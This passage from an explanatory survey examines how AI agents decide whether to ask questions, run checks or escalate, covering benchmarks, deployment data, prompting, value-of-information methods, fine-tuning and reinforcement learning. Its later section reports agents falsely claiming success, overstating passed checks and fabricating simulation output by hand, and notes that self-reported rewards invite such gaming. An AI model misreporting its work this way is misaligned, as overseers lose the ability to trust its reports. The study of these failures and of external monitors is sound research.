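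Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the details, but 39.3% when it had to ask for them. On the programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. GPT-5.3-Codex rarely asked questions. It raised only 14% of the missing details in the database tasks, and its success rate on those tasks fell from 86.0% to 5.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised 59% of the missing details in the database tasks, but nearly two thirds of its questions were irrelevant.

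The fall in solved tasks makes the agents' judgement look worse than it is, because an agent has to close every gap to solve a task. An agent with an independent 90% chance of closing each of four gaps can solve at most 66% of the tasks.

Scores have risen quickly since then. In May, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) still reported a ceiling of about 30% for agents that had to ask, in *HiL-Dynamics*. By early December, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page ranked Muse Wonder 1.0 first with 79.67 and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 77.33. The page doesn't label the score, but it is probably the percentage of tasks solved, since GPT-5.4's 9.67 is close to the 9.3% that the benchmark's original results imply. Better models account for only part of the rise. Claude Opus 4.6's own score went from 24 to 38 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 20 to 35, so Scale Labs has probably also changed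 how it runs the test.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which chose almost perfectly in Chu and Huang's scenarios, scored 32.33 on the same ranking. In those scenarios, the prompt described every uncertainty and gave the price of every test. The gap suggests that judging what a check is worth and noticing that one is needed are separate skills, although the two benchmarks differ in many other ways, and in one of them the programming itself can also go wrong.

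#### What deployed agents do

Benchmarks can't show how often agents ask in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering test results or diagnostic information (21%) and clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13%).

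An agent with a sensible policy would ask more often on harder tasks, but so could an agent that asked the wrong questions. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. The data show how many questions the agent asks, but not its precision or recall in HiL-Bench's terms.

The stakes in deployment are also usually lower than in the benchmarks. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. If a user can easily undo a mistake, fewer questions are worth the interruption. Claude Code still seems to have asked too little in some cases. The most common reason users interrupted it, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or to correct it.

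## How agents are trained to escalate

Developers can change how readily an agent checks or escalates in four main ways. They can put the relevant probabilities and the downsides of checking and not checking in its prompt, or let a separate program calculate what a check is worth. They can also fine-tune the model on worked examples of the calculation, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on tasks where every check lowers its reward. All four depend on an estimate of how often the agent is right, which is often unreliable.

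### The habits models start with

Models' escalation thresholds differ widely before anyone tries to correct them. The table gives the thresholds of all eight models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested with forecasts of known accuracy. The cases came from records of hotel bookings, loan applications, Wikipedia comments and film ratings. The researchers found each threshold by fitting a straight line to the model's escalation rates.

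| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half of the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

A figure above 100% means the model, according to the fitted line, would escalate more than half the time even if the forecast were always right. Model size doesn't explain the differences. The larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini is much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

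The researchers also ran the test without the forecast. If a model then escalated 40% of the time, they took its estimate of its own accuracy to be the forecast accuracy at which it had previously escalated 40% of the time. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of a model and a type of case (66%). GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was as much as 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on toxic comments. Because the method infers confidence from behaviour, a model that escalates more often just because the forecast is missing will look less confident than it is.

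How accurate a model thought it was had little relation to how often it escalated. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy, 97%, but still escalated most of its cases. A developer therefore has to measure both before deciding what to correct.

### Putting the numbers in the prompt

The simplest correction is to tell the model how much worse a wrong action is than an escalation. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two of the models that it is four times as bad, which means a model should act only when its chance of being right is above 75%. The table shows how often each model made the better choice.

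| What the model got | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast accuracy only | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy and costs | 75.8% | 63.9% |
| Accuracy and more reasoning | 73.2% | 61.9% |
| Accuracy, costs and more reasoning | 87.1% | 78.8% |

In the last row, GPT-5-mini had both numbers and time to reason. It only had to compare the accuracy with 75%, yet it made the wrong choice in about one in eight cases.

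Some models ask more clarifying questions when the penalty for asking rises. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models ambiguous questions, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has, without saying whether they meant the men's or the women's team. A model could guess, answer for several meanings or ask which one the user meant. A perfect answer earned 100 points, and the prompt stated how many points the model would lose for asking a clarifying question. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked in 24% of conversations when there was no penalty, 34% when the penalty was 2 points and 50% when it was 20. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often as the penalty rose, dropping from 34% to 22%.

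Giving an agent probabilities can help much more than giving it only the penalty for checking. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested the small model Qwen3-8B on a version of Pandora's problem. One of three boxes contains a prize, and the agent can guess which one or open boxes first, but each opening multiplies the prize by a discount factor. Suppose two boxes remain, one with a 70% chance of holding the prize and the other with a 30% chance. If the factor is 0.8, guessing is worth 0.7 and opening a box is worth 0.8, since it reveals where the prize is. If the factor is 0.6, opening a box is worth only 0.6, so the agent should guess.

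Qwen3-8B matched the optimal strategy in 23% of 100 problems without the probabilities and in 94% with them. Its average reward rose from 0.476 to 0.625, compared with 0.649 for the optimal strategy. With its reasoning switched off, it matched the optimal strategy in only 20% of problems, even with the probabilities. The model could hardly have played well without knowing which box was more likely, so the rise from 23% to 94% mainly shows that a small model can do the calculation once it has the inputs.

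In practice, somebody has to produce those inputs. Ding and colleagues also tested factual questions that the model could answer from memory or after retrieving a document. If γ is the discount for retrieving, it should retrieve when

γ × P(right after retrieving) ≥ P(right from memory)

With γ = 0.5 and a 58% chance of being right after retrieval, the model should retrieve if its chance of answering correctly from memory is at most 29%. To estimate that chance, the researchers asked the model how confident it was. Its stated confidence was badly miscalibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.618. Rescaling the confidence scores using questions with known answers cut the error to 0.029.

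Supplying these estimates raised the average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293. The average was 0.226 when the model never retrieved and 0.213 when it always did, so most of the gain came from letting the model choose whether to retrieve. Its choices did follow the rule more closely with the estimates.

### Calculating the value outside the model

A program can also do the comparison itself and use the language model only for the probabilities. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies Raiffa and Schlaifer's formula to questions an agent might ask its user. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each candidate question, it predicts the possible answers and how each would change those probabilities. From these, the program calculates each question's value minus its cost, as in the drone example. The agent asks the question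 with the highest net value, or acts without asking if none is positive.

Suppose an agent is 60% sure a user wants the cheapest flight and 40% sure they want the fastest. The right booking earns 10 points and the wrong one earns none. Booking the cheapest flight now earns 6 points on average, and asking first earns 10 before any penalty for asking. The agent should therefore ask if the penalty is less than 4 points.

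Dong and colleagues tested the method on flight choices, online shopping and a guessing game with yes-or-no questions. In the game, identifying an animal earned 1 point and identifying a patient's disease earned 10, so an extra question was worth more when guessing a disease. For each penalty for asking a question, the table compares the method with the best of several simpler rules, using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

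| Cost per question | Best simpler rule | Its average score | Score with value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

The comparison favours the simpler rules, because the researchers picked the best one for each cost after seeing the results. A real agent would have to know in advance that a 90% cut-off works well when the cost of a question is low and poorly when it is high. Even so, calculating the value did at least as well as the best simpler rule in 18 of 20 conditions across all tasks and costs.

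An agent with correct probabilities asks only when it expects to gain, so it can't do worse on average than if it asked nothing. At a cost of 0.20, the tested agent did almost a point worse, which suggests that it overestimated what its questions would achieve. The models' probabilities were reasonably calibrated for animals but less so for diseases, where the stakes were highest. Choosing the question with the highest estimated value may make the problem worse, because it favours questions whose value the model has overestimated.

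The calculation can also take a lot of computation when there are many possible checks. In *ActiveEvidence*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a controller for an agent that must spend resources to preview or open images. The controller keeps upper and lower bounds on the value of each option, and stops calculating when the remaining uncertainty can't change the choice by more than a set tolerance. It evaluated about 20 interactions between images per decision instead of 191. When it stopped this way, it chose the same action as the full calculation 99.2% of the time. The shortcut therefore rarely changes the choice, but the controller's estimates can still be wrong.

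### Fine-tuning on worked examples

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on written solutions to teach it the calculation directly. Each solution converted the accuracy from the forecast into an error rate, multiplied that by the cost of an error, and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The examples covered hotels, loans and Wikipedia comments, and an error cost 2 to 50 times as much as an escalation.

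After fine-tuning, the model made the best choice in every test except on one wording of the hotel cases, where it scored 98.3%. The error there was on a case where both options cost the same. The model made no errors on film ratings, which it hadn't seen in training, so fine-tuning had taught it a procedure that carried over to a new subject.

The procedure still needs an accuracy to start from. Without the forecast, the model followed the template and made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%. Its arithmetic stayed correct and it still chose well about 84% of the time, but an agent that assumed 80% for every case would also usually be right, given how accurate the forecasts were. That agent would act when an error costs 2 or 4 times as much as an escalation and escalate when it costs 8 times as much or more. The accuracy of the individual case matters most at a ratio of 4, where the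 model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

The forest agent would do badly with this kind of training if nobody measured its error rates. If it made up a figure of 80%, which is below its 96% threshold for paying without a visit, it would send an inspector to every unflagged parcel, although those visits cost more than they save. It would write out a correct calculation each time, which could make the guess look like an analysis. This kind of fine-tuning is therefore useful where somebody measures how often the agent is right, for example with random audits, and gives the agent the result.

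Berant and colleagues had no worked solutions to copy, so they generated training examples by *self-play*. One copy of the model Gemma 2 9B played a user who knew which meaning was intended, and another played the assistant. They scored each conversation as

accuracy − α × (questions asked) − β × (words in the answer)

where α and β are the costs stated in the prompt. They then fine-tuned the assistant on the best conversations and repeated the process twice with the improved model.

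Training an assistant on only the highest-scoring conversations can reward lucky guesses. An assistant that guesses "men's team" gets the top score whenever the user happens to mean the men's team, and training on those cases would teach it to guess. Berant and colleagues therefore first found the sequence of moves with the highest average score across all the possible meanings, then trained only on conversations that followed that sequence.

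On ambiguous general-knowledge questions, the trained model averaged 6.6 points, compared with 1.3 for always answering directly. The same model without training averaged −34.5, partly because it gave long answers covering several meanings when the penalty per word was high. On questions about financial documents, the trained model scored 54.3, compared with 45.5 for always asking first.

It also asked less often as the price rose, from 55% of conversations when questions were free to 18% when they cost 20 points, and it adjusted smoothly to prices it hadn't seen in training. But it often adjusted in the wrong cases. When the price rose from 0 to 20, it made the right change in 45% of the general-knowledge cases where the best moves changed, and in 62% of the financial ones.

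### Reinforcement learning with priced checks

Reinforcement learning needs neither worked solutions nor stated probabilities, but it teaches whatever the reward favours. According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), developers mostly train search agents with a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it isn't. An agent that admits it doesn't know then earns nothing on a question that has an answer, so any guess with a chance of being right earns more on average.

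If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses x points, and escalating earns 0, the agent should answer only when its chance of being right is above x / (1 + x). A penalty of 9 points gives a threshold of 90%. A penalty of 99 points gives a threshold of 99%, and the forest agent would then escalate every parcel, because it is never more than 97.7% sure.

The price of a check matters just as much. Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025), in *Pay-Per-Search Models Are Abstention Models*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to answer questions with or without searching Wikipedia. In one version, a right answer earns

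λ^(m − n)

where m is the number of searches in this attempt, n is the fewest searches in any correct attempt at the same question, and λ is below 1. With λ = 0.5, each search beyond the fewest needed halves the reward. A wrong answer earns nothing.

Simply adding such a price often produced a model that always searched or never did. The usual training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), helps explain why. It samples several attempts at each question and reinforces those that beat the group's average:

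advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Suppose the model has learned to search once before every answer, and all its attempts at a question succeed. The attempts earn the same reward, so each has zero advantage and training doesn't change the habit. Because no attempt skips the search, training provides no evidence that the model already knew the answer.

Gul and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples in which a larger model had to search zero, one or two times, chosen at random. About 35% of these examples end in a wrong answer, but this does little harm because their purpose is to make the model try different numbers of searches, which reinforcement learning can then compare. The table shows results on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. OTC is an earlier method of penalizing searches.

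| Training | Right answers | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| No search tool | 26.0% | 0 |
| Free searches | 57.3% | 1.00 |
| OTC price | 58.9% | 1.00 |
| OTC price after varied examples | 59.8% | 1.00 |
| Strict price after varied examples | 56.4% | 0.64 |

Varied examples weren't enough on their own, because the OTC penalty for searching was too small. One needless search reduced the reward by only about 10%, so searching was a good choice unless the model was almost as likely to be right from memory. Under the strict penalty, an attempt that searches earns no reward if any attempt in the group answered correctly without searching. This cut searches by 36% and lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. On HotpotQA, where questions combine several facts, the model trained with the strict penalty got 53.3% right with 1.1 searches on average, while the model that searched freely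 got 56.3% right with 3.0.

The strict penalty can also fall on a sensible search. If a model guesses right one time in ten and five of its attempts skip the search, there is a 41% chance that at least one guess is right. If one is, the attempts that searched earn nothing. *SAAS* (2026) is more cautious. On questions that need a search, it penalises only searches beyond the fewest used in any correct attempt, and it adds no penalty where the need is unclear. The penalty also applies only to fully correct answers, so the agent can't gain by giving a wrong answer sooner.

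A model trained this way can also escalate. If it loses its search tool, a request to search becomes a sign that it doesn't know the answer, and the system can hand the question to a person. Gul and colleagues found that this worked about as well as training a model specifically to abstain.

#### When training settles on one habit

Ding and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with and without stated probabilities on a programming task. The agent had to load a data file without knowing its format, such as whether commas or semicolons separated the values. It could test one feature of the format for a penalty, or run its code and see whether it worked. File names gave hints, and a small separate model learned to turn them into probabilities. The table shows the average reward.

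| | Without probabilities | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.229 | 0.240 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.259 | 0.268 |

With the probabilities, the trained agent skipped the test before its first attempt at the code more often when running code took few resources. Without them, it always ran a test first, no matter how many resources the tests took. The file names in its training data contained the same hints, but it hadn't learned to use them this way.

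The difference in reward is only 0.009, or about 3.5%, so always testing first was a fairly good policy over the range of prices used. With 300 test files, a second training run could also change the gap. The fixed habit matters more if prices change after training, because an agent that ignores the price will keep testing when tests are no longer worth it. The average reward alone won't reveal this problem, but a developer can check for it by changing the stated price and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes.

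### Claims of checks that never happened

Training can reward checking only if someone can tell whether the agent checked. If the reward depends on the agent's own report, the agent can get the same reward with less work by claiming to have run tests it didn't run.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) looked for false reports in runs on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. They re-ran the benchmark's grading program on the saved files and compared the result with the agent's final message. They also traced the values in the agent's answers back to commands it had run or material it had read. The table shows how many of 97 tasks had each problem.

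| Model | False claim of success | Answer without traceable work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 49 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 35 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17 | 10 |
| Grok 4.7 | 13 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 13 |

Some of the false claims were about checks. About half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's were milder overstatements, typically that all checks had passed when the agent's own figures fell short. In most of the others, the agent reported its work as verified although a required file was missing or the result was wrong. In one run, an agent couldn't start the simulation software the task required, and built results by hand to resemble the software's output. The researchers could be sure it had done this because it said so in its messages.

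These figures don't show that the agents knew their reports were false, or that training caused the problem. The count of untraceable answers also misses most fabricated values that a program has written out, because they look like computed results. When Sediqin and colleagues planted correct values in clean runs, their method caught 36 of the 38 that had no source, but only 2 of the 45 that a program had written out.

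The three newest models in the table made fewer false claims than the other five. But a model that can judge what a check is worth may still report its results dishonestly. GPT-5.6 Sol chose almost perfectly when deciding which tests to buy in Chu and Huang's scenarios, yet here it falsely claimed success on 40 tasks.

A separate program, rather than the agent, can keep the record of checks. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) does this for reviews of public records, for example to decide whether a report of a software flaw is ready for investigation. Before the review starts, the system fixes which combinations of checks would justify each conclusion. A program outside the model then logs every check and rejects any conclusion that the log doesn't support.

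The first approach was simply to show the agent the rules and its own log. Qwen2.5-32B still reported conclusions that the records didn't support on 26.7% of 480 tasks. In 67 cases, its log contained a failed check on every possible route to the conclusion. An agent with no rules or log had a lower rate, 13.0%, but it reached a conclusion much less often.

With the outside program in charge, unsupported conclusions fell to zero, which the design guarantees if the rules and the logged results are correct. When the program only refused unsupported conclusions, the agent's score for supported ones fell from 38.0 to 30.1, out of a possible 59.2, because the agent settled for weak conclusions when further checks would have justified stronger ones. Pointing the agent to the missing checks raised the score to 45.5, and letting the program run them raised it to the maximum. The program was better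 than the agent at deciding which checks to run, at least where the rules could list them all in advance.

The guarantee no longer holds once the log includes a judgement. When the model had to interpret text instead of reading a fixed field, 4.6% of tasks ended in an unsupported conclusion, about the same as without the program (4.2%). Requiring a second, agreeing judgement lowered this to 0.8% but added 1.2 model calls per task. The rules can also be wrong. In a test with rules that a model had derived from an American regulation on clinical trials, 55 of 70 unsupported conclusions involved a deadline extension missing from the rules. For the forest agent, such a program could hold back a payment until an inspector's report was on file, but it couldn't check whether the inspector had visited the right parcel.
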